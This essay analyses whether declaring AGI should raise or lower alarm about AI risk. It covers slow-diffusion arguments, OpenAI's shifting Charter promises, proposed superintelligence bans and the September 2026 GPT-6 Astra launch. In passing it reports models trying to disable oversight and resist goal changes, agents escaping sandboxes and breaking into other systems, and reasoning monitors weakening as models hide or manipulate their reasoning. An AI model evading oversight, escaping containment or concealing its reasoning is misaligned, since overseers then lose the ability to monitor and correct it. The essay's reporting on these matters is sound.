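| A weaker system | 30% | 29% |

Some relief about the weaker system may still be justified. A listener who mistook it for the kind described in the warnings would have put the chance of a catastrophe that year at about 16% (0.30 × 50% plus 0.70 × 2%). On learning what it really was, they should lower that estimate to about 2%. They have good reason to be less alarmed about this system, but not about a stronger one. If a system of the kind described in the warnings arrives later, the estimate should return to 16%. A listener who had wrongly let their confidence in the warnings fall from 30% to 18% would put it at only 11%.

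People who issue warnings can make the opposite mistake of dismissing evidence against them. Suppose they say in advance that certain abilities would be dangerous, and a system with those abilities then runs for years without serious harm. Their warning has lost support, and deciding that the system was never real AGI doesn't restore it. This is another reason to specify the abilities beforehand. Gordon, who declared in *AGI is Here* that AGI had arrived, granted that people often use the word for a system that has completely solved continuous learning and has a robot body, and that the models of February 2026 were not AGI in this sense. A year without serious harm from those models would be weak evidence against warnings about AGI in this fuller sense, at least if the missing abilities are ones that would make it dangerous.

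### Narayanan and Kapoor's case for less alarm

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, offer a better reason for calm than an uneventful year. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", they argued that AI resembles earlier general-purpose technologies. *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) stresses that they did not mean AI was boring or unimportant, since they were comparing it to technologies such as electricity and the internet.

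*AGI is not a milestone*, published in Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter AI as Normal Technology in May 2025, argues that a declaration of AGI gives businesses, governments and safety researchers no reason to change their plans. The Manhattan Project had clearly succeeded once the bomb exploded, and the bomb's use had immediate consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor think that no particular level of AI ability has special significance, so they expect people to disagree about whether a company has reached AGI, and nothing dramatic to follow when one does.

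The economic part of the argument depends on how technologies spread. Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, illustrates the three stages with an example from law. Building a better language model is invention, turning it into a legal research tool is innovation, and getting law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. Diffusion is slow because organisations have to retrain people and rearrange work, and laws and customs have to adjust. Electricity and computing took decades to spread. Even during the Industrial Revolution, annual growth averaged less than 3%, and the period was extraordinary because that growth lasted so long.

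For example, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon outdo them. According to Prospect, he has since withdrawn that prediction, and the Mayo Clinic now employs 55% more radiologists than it did in 2016 while using more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology.

In discussing catastrophic risk, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which is what people allow it to affect. A bank, for example, can use a system that writes excellent code and still refuse it the power to run that code on the bank's servers without review. They expect companies to have strong commercial reasons to keep AI under supervision, with regulation reinforcing those reasons where necessary. They also see no level of ability at which human control suddenly becomes impossible.

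If they are right, anyone who feared that reaching AGI would bring sudden danger should be less afraid, whether or not a company has declared it. But their argument doesn't support people who relax because a declaration came and nothing happened. If the declaration carries no information about danger, the calm that follows it carries none either. They objected to a similar inference on AI as Normal Technology, after the release of GPT-5 raised interest in their work. They found it strange that disappointment with one product should change people's view of where AI was heading.

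### Delayed effects

If AI takes decades to transform the economy, the first years will look ordinary whether the eventual change is enormous or slight, so people can't use an ordinary year to predict which it will be. The stronger the argument for slow diffusion, the less people can infer from an ordinary year about the size of the eventual change.

Altman usually qualified his reassurances by saying that larger changes could come later. At DealBook, as Heath reports, he expected little economic disruption at first but added, "And then maybe a lot changes." A month later, according to Fortune (2025), he said on a podcast, "Eventually, I think the whole economy transforms." His December 2025 proposal also allowed that AGI would change the world in the long term. A listener who remembers only that AGI "will matter much less" misses the long-term part of his forecast.

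Whether a delay reduces urgency depends on how long the precautions take. If a harm is ten years away and a government needs eight years to pass a law, build an agency and train its staff, it can wait at most two years before starting.

The diffusion argument also covers some dangers much better than others. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in *AI as Normal Technology* that their case about jobs rests on slow adoption, but that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt anything. For misuse, they look at whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more, and at how well society can absorb attacks. They want governments to invest heavily in this resilience, and warn that those that don't may be forced into harsher and less effective measures later. By their account, Thompson accepts the economic half of their view but thinks that AI's unpredictable new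 abilities justify "extraordinary" intervention, including limits on what companies may release. The two sides disagree about which precautions to take, and neither thinks that a calm labour market has settled the question.

It is uncertain whether AI will spread slowly. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, Narayanan argues that AI's speed is limited because it often has to learn to handle unusual cases by doing real tasks inside real organisations. Cotra asks what would happen if models got better at applying what they learn where data is plentiful to areas where it is scarce. Each new use would then need less practice on the job, so AI could spread faster. Narayanan and Kapoor also grant that they could be wrong about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever more capable successors, and they favour early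 warning systems for it. They add that it could begin well before or long after a system qualifies as AGI, so a harmless AGI would not prove that the danger had passed.

### Altman's own warnings

Altman has also argued against the complacency that his remarks might encourage. In Stanford eCorner's *The Subtle Dangers of AGI* (2024), he says he worries about the subtle dangers because people are more likely to overlook them than cataclysmic ones. One is that society may not adapt quickly enough to the long-term changes. Earlier that year, at Davos, he had said it was reassuring that people were ready to carry on as normal. In the October 2025 interview, he described societies as far more adaptable than anyone thinks. But he said a few minutes later that although no "really scary giant risk" had emerged so far, that "doesn't mean it never will", and that he expected "some really bad stuff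 to happen".

Sam Altman's tone became more urgent in 2026, when he also expressed support for pacing, which means deliberately limiting the speed of frontier development. Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world “not prepared” as AGI feels close* (2026) reports that in New Delhi in February he called the pace of progress "stressful and anxiety-inducing". Two months after proposing that everyone agree AGI had already arrived, he said it was "pretty close at this point".

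The clearest contrast with the "whooshing by" remarks came on 6 April, at an event for OpenAI's new policy proposals on superintelligence. In the transcript, OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2026), Altman recalls the weeks before the Covid-19 lockdowns of 2020, when OpenAI's researchers were following the case numbers every day and planning to work from home. One night he put on a mask and walked through San Francisco for hours, looking into crowded restaurants and bars. Life around him "felt totally normal". He said he had not felt that so acutely again until now. With AI, he said, "the change has already happened", because the models had reached a certain level, but society had not yet digested it.

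In December Altman treated the lack of visible change as a reason to stop arguing about AGI and move on, but in April it worried him. Normal daily life doesn't show which view is right, since San Francisco's restaurants would have been just as full in February 2020 if COVID had been about to die out. The case numbers justified the researchers' alarm then, and anyone could look them up. Altman's alarm in 2026 rested partly on models OpenAI had not yet released, which people outside the company could not examine.

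## How saying AGI has arrived can raise alarm

Saying that AGI has arrived can also make people feel that action is more urgent. Those who expect superintelligence to follow AGI may think less time remains before it. Companies and governments that promised to do something when AGI came may find that they now have to do it. People who had thought of AI's dangers as vague and distant may start to see them as present.

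### Less time before superintelligence

Suppose a person expects AGI in five years and superintelligence five years after that. They want regulation in force before superintelligence arrives, and they think a government needs three years to put it in place, so it could wait up to seven years before starting. A company then announces that it has built AGI, and the person believes it. Superintelligence now seems five years away, so the government could wait only two years.

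This is correct only if the announced system is the AGI from which the person counted the second five years. They may have meant a system that could do nearly all of an AI researcher's work, and so speed up the development of its successors. If the company means only that its chatbot can handle a wide range of topics, the system the person had in mind may still be five years away, which would leave them as much slack as before.

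| What the person believes | Years until superintelligence | Years of slack |
|---|---|---|
| Before the announcement: AGI is five years away | 10 | 7 |
| The announced system is the AGI they had in mind | 5 | 2 |
| The AGI they had in mind is still two and a half years away | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| The AGI they had in mind is still five years away | 10 | 7 |
| The announced system is the AGI they had in mind, and superintelligence will follow in one year | 1 | −2 |

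Someone who cannot tell whether they have two years or seven before they must act should not plan on the average. A government that waited four and a half years would be too late in the first case and needlessly early in the second. If it started within two years, it would be in time in both.

Readers can easily count from the wrong system. A reader who accepted Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's declaration in 2023 and added five years would expect superintelligence in 2028. Counting from Brockman's declaration in September 2026 instead gives 2031. The 2023 models were much weaker than the 2026 ones, so the same interval is unlikely to be right for both.

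People also disagree about how long the interval will be. *The Problem*, an essay on the dangers of superintelligence, argues that AI is unlikely to stay for long at the level of the best human scientists. Developers can sometimes give a system ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips, but nobody can enlarge a human brain that way. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports on a plan to slow the race, written by six people including the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. Another of the six, Thomas Larsen, wants superintelligence to take perhaps a decade to develop, "as opposed to just a single year". If it took one year, regulation in the example would arrive two years late.

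*The Problem* also advises against thinking in terms of "human-level" AI at all, because weak systems will have a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills and strong ones will probably fall well outside the human range. If so, there may be no clear starting point to count from.

### Promises that depend on AGI

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before it did, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI said it feared that the last stage of development would become a race with no time for adequate precautions. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

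OpenAI's promise to stop competing depends on a forecast, so it should take effect before anyone declares AGI. OpenAI would normally have to stop if it thought a careful rival had a 60% chance of building AGI first within two years, but it could continue if it put the chance at 40%. Waiting for the rival to announce success would defeat the purpose, because the dangerous part of the race would be over.

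A declaration by OpenAI itself could seem to end the promise, which covers a rival that comes close "before we do". If OpenAI has already built AGI, no rival can get there first. But it is not clear that any current model meets the Charter's economic definition of AGI. If none does, a rival could still reach AGI in the Charter's sense before OpenAI, and the promise would still apply. A company could therefore seem free of a demanding promise just by using "AGI" more loosely than it did when it made the promise. There is no evidence that Brockman had this in mind in September 2026.

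*OpenAI #16*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes the New Yorker's account of an early dispute over the charter's "merge-and-assist" clause between Altman and Dario Amodei, who later left OpenAI and now runs its rival Anthropic. Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands with the clause at the top, and Altman agreed to it. As OpenAI's deal with Microsoft was closing, Amodei found that it let Microsoft block any OpenAI merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled. Altman denied that the provision existed, and Amodei read it aloud to him. OpenAI could still have stopped competing under this provision, but Microsoft could have blocked a merger, the fullest kind of assistance.

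OpenAI has neither clearly withdrawn the promise nor repeated it. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April 2026, sets out five principles to guide the company's work, and the promise is not among them. Altman wrote that OpenAI expected periods when it would need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Euronews (2026) took this to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project. But *Our principles* doesn't mention the Charter, which was still on OpenAI's website in June with the promise intact. Altman also committed to being transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's operating principles change, but he didn't explain why he left out the promise.

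The new wording is harder to hold OpenAI to because no forecast or declaration would oblige the company to act. It was also doubtful that anyone would enforce the old promise. The nonprofit that oversees OpenAI's business could in principle insist on it, but Not For Private Gain (2026), which monitors the company's restructuring, sees early signs that the nonprofit is providing less oversight than the restructuring agreements were meant to ensure.

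Other companies made promises that depend on how dangerous their systems are rather than on whether they have reached AGI. Senator Bernie Sanders's office lists several of them in its case for banning superintelligence. Meta said it would "stop development", and OpenAI said it would "halt further development", if their technology went beyond what they could operate safely. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause scaling or delay deployment if its models outpaced its safeguards. Sanders's office says that none of the three has taken meaningful steps to keep its promise.

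According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 in response to an AI agent's escape from a training sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it. Whether a company had to keep these promises did not depend on whether it called its model AGI.

### From a future danger to a present one

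People can put off thinking about a danger while it remains hypothetical. Frazier, Rozenshtein and Salib (2024) tried to end that delay in *OpenAI's Latest Model Shows AGI Is Inevitable. Now What?*, a December 2024 article for the legal site Lawfare. They were responding to o3, a new OpenAI model that had scored 87.5% on the ARC-AGI puzzles, where the benchmark for people was 85%. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-4o, had scored 5%.

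They considered it "largely irrelevant" whether o3 was AGI, and did not say that it was. They thought o3 already raised the practical concerns that debates about AGI were meant to address, so those debates should move "from the theoretical to the concrete" and Congress should treat AGI as inevitable. They cited the performance of o1, OpenAI's previous model, which had done substantially better than its predecessors on questions about the tacit knowledge needed for laboratory biology. The need for this knowledge had long been thought a barrier to making bioweapons. They also cited two recent studies, which found that advanced models sometimes tried to disable oversight or resist having their goals changed.

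They argued that the time for making rules was running out because of the way AI spreads. Freely available models had matched GPT-3 within two years of its release, and they expected the same to happen with o3. Once many people had such systems, the systems would be much harder for governments to control. They wanted coordination between countries, plans for workers who lost their jobs, and governance frameworks in place before models crossed critical thresholds.

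The article's evidence that AGI was near has held up less well than its evidence of danger. François Chollet, who designed the puzzles, called o3 a surprising and important advance but said it was not AGI, which would arrive only when nobody could devise tasks that were easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. Low AI scores on his next set of puzzles in 2025 proved him right. Readers who were alarmed because o3 looked like AGI would then have had reason to relax, but those worried about biology or about models that resisted oversight would not, because neither problem depended on the puzzles.

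Frazier and colleagues wrote that the window for making rules was "closing rapidly". Twenty-one months later, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Lehane (2026), was still asking Congress for mandatory national safety requirements, arguing that AI had reached "a new chapter" in its capabilities. Both may have been right, since a window can narrow for years without closing. But when nobody says how we would know it had closed, people who keep hearing the warning can't check it and may stop believing it.

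### Deadlines before and after AGI

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July 2026, Hassabis used the nearness of AGI as a reason to act before it came. He thought AGI was probably only "a few short years away" and called the remaining time a "precious window". He was confident that researchers could manage the technical risks, but only if they had enough time, which he thought an intense commercial and geopolitical race was denying them. He argued that progress was outrunning people's understanding of the technology, and that with so much uncertainty and such high stakes, caution was the sensible strategy.

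Two months later Brockman and Huang said that AGI had arrived. Anyone who believed them and had accepted Hassabis's deadline would have concluded that the deadline had passed. In the earlier example, AGI was five years away and regulation took three, so a person who wanted regulation in place before AGI would have had two years to spare. After the announcement, they would expect regulation to arrive three years late. They might demand emergency measures or decide that it was too late to act. A politician who had never wanted the rules could use the missed deadline as an excuse to drop them.

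Hassabis does not have to accept that the window has closed. By AGI he means a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the brain, a much higher standard than generality alone, so he and Brockman could both be right by their own definitions. Neither his reasons for caution nor his timetable for oversight depends on whether AGI has been declared. He pointed to the problems that models already posed for cybersecurity, and expected that nuclear and biological threats might soon follow. The standards body he proposed would select models for testing by their benchmark results, whether or not anyone called them AGI. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that he wanted the body at work before the end of the year.

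A limit on superintelligence avoids the problem more directly, because the limit would still matter after AGI arrives. Andrea Miotti runs ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for human control of advanced AI. In September 2026, his *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urged governments to act at once "instead of waiting for another warning shot". *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026), from that June, defines superintelligence as AI that is vastly more capable than humans, fully autonomous, and able to overpower a country's security institutions. Miotti sees no technical way to keep people in control of it, because developers grow models from data without knowing how the models work inside, and models are improving much faster than the research into controlling them. Even if one scientist found a way to control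 it, he argues, a rival company or country could ignore the solution. He concludes that only an international ban would work.

Miotti thinks that countries could enforce a ban for now because so few companies can supply what it takes to build advanced AI. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced chips, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands builds. The largest data centres use as much power as small cities and are easy to see from space. Countries that joined the ban could respond to violations with export controls and sanctions. But algorithms and chips are becoming more efficient, and within a few years a group might need so little equipment that nobody could detect it. Miotti thinks a ban can be enforced only until monitoring stops working, and declaring that AGI has arrived doesn't change when that happens.

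His argument depends on how quickly the necessary equipment shrinks, which he does not estimate beyond "a few years". His comparison with nuclear weapons also has a problem, because the same chips can run a hospital's software or train a dangerous model. A satellite can show that a data centre exists, but inspectors would need to know what was happening inside. He could reply that this calls for stricter inspection, and that a few huge sites are still far easier to inspect than thousands of small ones.

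Support for limits on superintelligence is broad but far from universal. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reports that in October 2025 scientists and public figures called for a prohibition until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably. Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes him as the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. In the same month as Sanders's proposal, more than 70 British lawmakers asked their government to support a ban. The government replied that this was not the right approach, according to Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026).

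OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Brockman and Altman published on 30 November 2026, also argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin, each step past a threshold would require proof of adequate safeguards, and the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Brockman could hold that AGI had arrived in September and ask for these limits in November without contradicting himself.

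However, OpenAI's proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be or who would check that companies obeyed it. A developer trying to escape a ban on superintelligence could deny that its system qualified, much as a developer seeking attention could declare its system AGI. A measurable threshold would make that denial harder, provided governments or companies agreed on it before a system came near it.

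### A public turn to alarm

Some people who worry about catastrophic AI predict that the public will quickly become alarmed once AI seems competent in the way a person is. They argue that most people base their opinions on chatbots, which answer a question and then stop. A system that remembered, pursued its own goals for weeks and acted without waiting for instructions would seem much more threatening. Many experts who dismiss the danger do so mainly because they doubt such a system is coming soon, and they would lose that reason once they saw one. Those who predict this alarm compare it to the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, when attitudes changed within weeks, partly because a few frightened people warned everyone they knew.

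The prediction could fail even if AI becomes as capable as they expect. People might split along party lines, as they did over climate change, or accept the risks because AI makes things cheaper. A sudden panic might come too late or produce hasty rules. The prediction is about how people will react to what they see AI do. Calling a familiar chatbot AGI doesn't give it new memory or goals, so the label would cause this kind of alarm only if it led people to look more closely at what the newest systems can do.

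*So where's this AI thing going*, a LessWrong post from September 2026, described the range of respectable opinion about AI risk as already shifting. It attributed the shift to an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the public resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic. This is one writer's impression. The essay and the resignation were also warnings from insiders about danger, which could have alarmed people whether or not anyone had declared AGI that month.

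### Fatalism

Someone who believes that AGI is already here could reasonably conclude that it is too late to regulate. For example, if superintelligence is one year away and regulation takes three, a law started today will not be ready in time.

Other people think regulation was never possible. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* calls a ban "laughable" because no Western leader would risk falling behind in an arms race that could decide future wars. Its author doesn't despair at this, because he believes that creating superintelligent successors is humanity's cosmic duty. But a reader who dreads superintelligence could accept his account of the race and give up.

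The disagreement is about whether a country that built superintelligence would control it. If it would, every government has a reason to build it first, and a ban looks hopeless. If nobody could control it, winning the race would bring no advantage. A June 2026 commentary from RUSI, a British defence institute, argues that nobody could, and that all states therefore share an interest in a ban. It recommends that Britain prohibit superintelligence at home and then build a coalition. Even if this argument is right, it can affect what governments do only if they believe it, and a company's announcement that it has built AGI is little evidence of whether anyone could control a far more capable system.

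People who believe a technology is inevitable may still push for action. Frazier and colleagues called AGI inevitable to persuade Congress to prepare for it. Similarly, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) found that executives and researchers at competing AI companies were increasingly convinced that they could not safely slow down on their own, so they were asking governments and rivals to impose restraint on everyone.

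A government that is too late for one measure can still have time for others. A law that takes three years is useless against a danger one year away, but a testing body that takes months to set up might help. Governments could also try to lengthen the time available. Kokotajlo told Axios that delaying superintelligence would give society more time to prepare and to solve the problems it brings. If countries managed to stretch its development from one year to ten, as Larsen hopes, the person in the example would have seven years to spare instead of being two years late. It is harder to say whether countries could arrange such a delay within the first year, and doubting that they could is a better reason for fatalism than the use of the word "AGI".

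## The declarations of September 2026 and what followed

September 2026 is a good month in which to look at whether calling a system AGI changes how alarmed people are. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the 3rd. Its president, Greg Brockman, said the same day that he thought AGI was here, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia said so without qualification on the 6th. Calls to slow AI development grew louder over the following days. The declarations may not have been the cause, because Astra could do things that earlier models could not, some of them dangerous, and many people inside the AI companies had been worried about the pace since the summer.

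### Brockman's "AGI era"

At the launch briefing, Brockman said he believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he ended with the welcome quoted in its headline. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, quotes a more cautious remark: "It's not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era." Brockman had once expected AGI to arrive all at once, but now thought it had come piece by piece.

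OpenAI's official launch posts listed benchmark results and did not use the term AGI, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). Information Age reports that Altman had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast. The AGI clause had been gone since April, so Brockman's statements could not change what OpenAI owed Microsoft.

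In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, which took place before the launch, the interviewer asked whether AI systems that work best with few rules must end up uncontrollable. Brockman replied that "we're into the AGI era now", and that Astra, or the model just before or after it, would cross most people's threshold for AGI. He also said that safety, security and alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) were "becoming almost the bottleneck to development", and that OpenAI was building systems that people could control. Someone who saw only "AGI era" in a headline would have missed these points about safety and control. Brockman treated the arrival of AGI as a reason to raise safety standards, whereas Altman had treated it as a reason to move on.

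Anyone following the news of the launch learned of the AGI label at the same time as several unrelated reasons for concern. Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated "critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that it might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI kept the model's most advanced hacking abilities from ordinary customers. It also acknowledged that, in tests of whether Astra could evade oversight, the model was harder to monitor than the company wanted.

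### Astra's two scores

Astra's most striking result was on ARC-AGI-3, the third version of the ARC puzzles. The test consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to work out both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%. According to Forlini, OpenAI's previous best model had scored 7.8%.

The two scores come from different harnesses, which are the programs that connect a model to a test. ARC Prize uses the same standard harness for every company's models, and in it a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The second harness uses features that OpenAI designed for Astra. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on earlier work. With the second harness, Astra at its highest reasoning setting needed fewer moves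 than the median human player on 96% of levels.

The higher score is a fair measure of what a customer could get from Astra. But ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should also solve the games in the standard harness, where Astra fell well short. ARC Prize called Astra a step change in what models can do, but wrote, "we are not claiming that it is AGI." The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of what people do at work. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, but TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* notes that results from one of the company's own benchmarks of such work were missing.

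ARC Prize's *Results* shows that by 10 November, models from Google and Anthropic had, like Astra, scored above 97%. If a near-perfect score on these games were enough to count as AGI, three companies would have achieved it within ten weeks.

### Huang's declaration

"AGI has arrived," Huang wrote on X on Sunday 6 September. He congratulated OpenAI and said it had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's chips, with another 400,000 "coming online next". He was replying to Chase Lochmiller, the chief executive of Crusoe, which built OpenAI's data centre campus in Abilene, Texas. Lochmiller had called Abilene "the birthplace of AGI". By Monday morning, Huang's post had more than 10 million views.

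Both men had money at stake. Besides its $30 billion investment in OpenAI, Nvidia held a total of $99 billion in shares of its own customers, according to The Next Web. It had not yet booked the revenue from those 400,000 chips. Crusoe was raising about $3 billion at a valuation of nearly $30 billion, and lenders are likely to find a data center more attractive if it is known as the birthplace of AGI than if it is known for running a chatbot.

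Gary Marcus, who had disputed the Noema essay in 2023, asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. Roytburg (2026) reports his question in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, along with a more substantive objection. Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, had listed ten things a well-educated adult can do, such as laughing at the right moments in a film or mastering a new video game within hours. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that by this sort of standard "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI". Halperin gave the example of a model that took three hours, under constant supervision, to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. But that model was GPT-5.6, so the example is weak evidence about Astra.

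The list is the stronger objection, because a financial interest doesn't make a claim false. Huang's record is another reason for doubt. He had already declared AGI on Lex Fridman's podcast in March 2026, taking it to mean the ability to create a $1 billion company. His September post didn't mention that test. Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* gives another definition that he and Nvidia have used, top-tier scores on professional and standardised exams. A model could pass every such exam and still be unable to run a business. Nobody had yet pointed to a billion-dollar company built by an AI agent, or by one person using AI, so the analyst Gil Luria called the March test "a hypothetical".

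### Pachocki's essay

On the same Sunday, OpenAI published *An Alien Mind*, an essay by its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), who wrote that the moment called for "extreme caution". He thought no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards, and he wanted governments to make international coordination a top priority.

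Pachocki's main technical worry was that monitoring models' reasoning was becoming less reliable. Models like Astra write out much of their reasoning before they act, and OpenAI's researchers read it for signs of bad intentions. They avoid rewarding or punishing what the model writes there, so that training doesn't teach it to hide anything. Pachocki gave three reasons for his worry. The reasoning increasingly mixes with messages to people and other AI systems, which OpenAI does have to supervise. Models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. They can also do more without writing anything down.

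These problems matter more if AI starts to build its own successors. Pachocki expected that progress could continue at its current speed until that happened. A second OpenAI post that day described the company's progress toward it. Fortune (2026) reports that in mid-August OpenAI's researchers were running more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. People still had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took AI agents between four and eight hours.

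Huang and Pachocki were mostly answering different questions, although The Next Web presents them as reading the same model in opposite ways. A system could be AGI and still be unsafe to scale up. Pachocki did not say whether Astra was AGI, and his argument makes the answer fairly unimportant. He wrote that AI doesn't have to match every human ability to be very useful or very dangerous, and "just needs to surpass enough of them".

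OpenAI sells AI too, so Pachocki's warning also deserves some scrutiny. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, told his followers that technology companies often say one thing and pay lobbyists to do the opposite. Axios reports that he cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. A slowdown that binds every company would also hurt OpenAI less than slowing down alone. Still, Pachocki was admitting a weakness in his own company's safety methods, which is harder to explain as marketing than a claim to have built AGI.

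### What the markets did

US markets were closed on Monday 7 September for Labor Day, so investors could first react to Huang's post on Tuesday. Nvidia's shares fell by 2%. Shares in CoreWeave, a heavily indebted company that rents out computing power, rose by 15%, and shares in SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest backers, rose by 2%. Nvidia's shares had fallen by 0.3% after Huang's declaration in March.

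Roytburg infers that investors either did not believe Huang or had already priced AGI in. Luria thought they were responding to Astra by trading shares in the companies that depend most on OpenAI, and that they sold Nvidia, because it is so large, to raise money for other AI shares. His explanation is plausible, and it doesn't require anybody to have cared about the term AGI. OpenAI also announced on Tuesday that an unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, so nobody can attribute that day's trading to Huang's post alone.

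Halperin thinks share prices are a poor place to look for signs of AGI. OpenAI and Anthropic were both private companies, competition might keep AI profits low, and fear of cyberattacks or worse could make investors abandon shares. He prefers real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. People who expect to be much richer in future have less reason to save now, so borrowers have to offer them higher rates. By his rule of thumb, each extra percentage point of expected growth should add about one point to real rates. If investors believed forecasts that AI would bring growth of 10% a year, real rates would be near 10%. Real rates had risen by three or four points since 2021, partly because of spending on data centres, but Astra added very little.

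In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) looked for such effects around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. They found that yields on long-term US government bonds fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Halperin thinks this suggests that the releases disappointed investors on average.

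The study's details fit that explanation badly. Andrews and Farboodi sorted the releases by how forecasts changed on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. The falls in yields were statistically significant only around releases after which the typical forecast for AGI moved *earlier*. It would be odd for investors to be disappointed by news that AGI is closer, unless they had been expecting even more. Other economists have proposed that AI gains go mainly to wealthy people who save much of their income, which raises demand for safe bonds. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, thetwocents favours another explanation, that higher productivity would improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, but that their data cannot show why yields fall.

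Even with a cleaner result, interest rates would say little about concern for safety, because hope and fear push them in the same direction. Someone who doubts that they will be alive in twenty years has as little reason to save as someone who expects to be rich. If we leave out the effect of uncertainty, which Andrews and Farboodi found to be small, a simple version of the theory is:

real interest rate ≈ impatience + (risk aversion × expected growth) + yearly chance of an extreme outcome

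An "extreme outcome" here is one that makes money worthless, such as human extinction or an economy so abundant that nobody needs to buy anything. Andrews and Farboodi set risk aversion at 2 and calculate that the average release lowered expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year. That would lower the rate by 2 × 0.049 = 0.098 points, but so would a 0.098-point fall in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome. The rate alone doesn't reveal which of the two changed, or whether investors had come to expect less danger or less abundance.

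| Change in what investors believe | Effect on the real interest rate |
|---|---|
| Growth will be 0.5 points a year higher | Up 1 point |
| The yearly chance of extinction is 1 point higher | Up 1 point |
| The yearly chance of limitless abundance is 1 point higher | Up 1 point |
| Growth will be 0.5 points higher, but the chance of extinction is 1 point lower | No change |

Share prices have a different limitation: they depend on what a company's owners will earn, and much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people. An investor might think Astra will help criminals hack into hospitals and still buy CoreWeave, because the hospitals' defenders will need computing power too. Share prices would fall if investors expected either strict new rules or weak sales, so a fall alone wouldn't show which they expected. And because nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will die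 out, a trader who is certain of it has no profitable way to move the price.

### What came before the declarations

Alarm within the industry was already high by the end of July. OpenAI had disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from an isolated environment and broken into other companies' systems. A week later, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) lists Pachocki and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the signatories.

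The statement asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Its stated reason was that the companies might be close to automating AI research. The term AGI does not appear in it. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a count that puts the signatories at 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, though many of them held senior posts.

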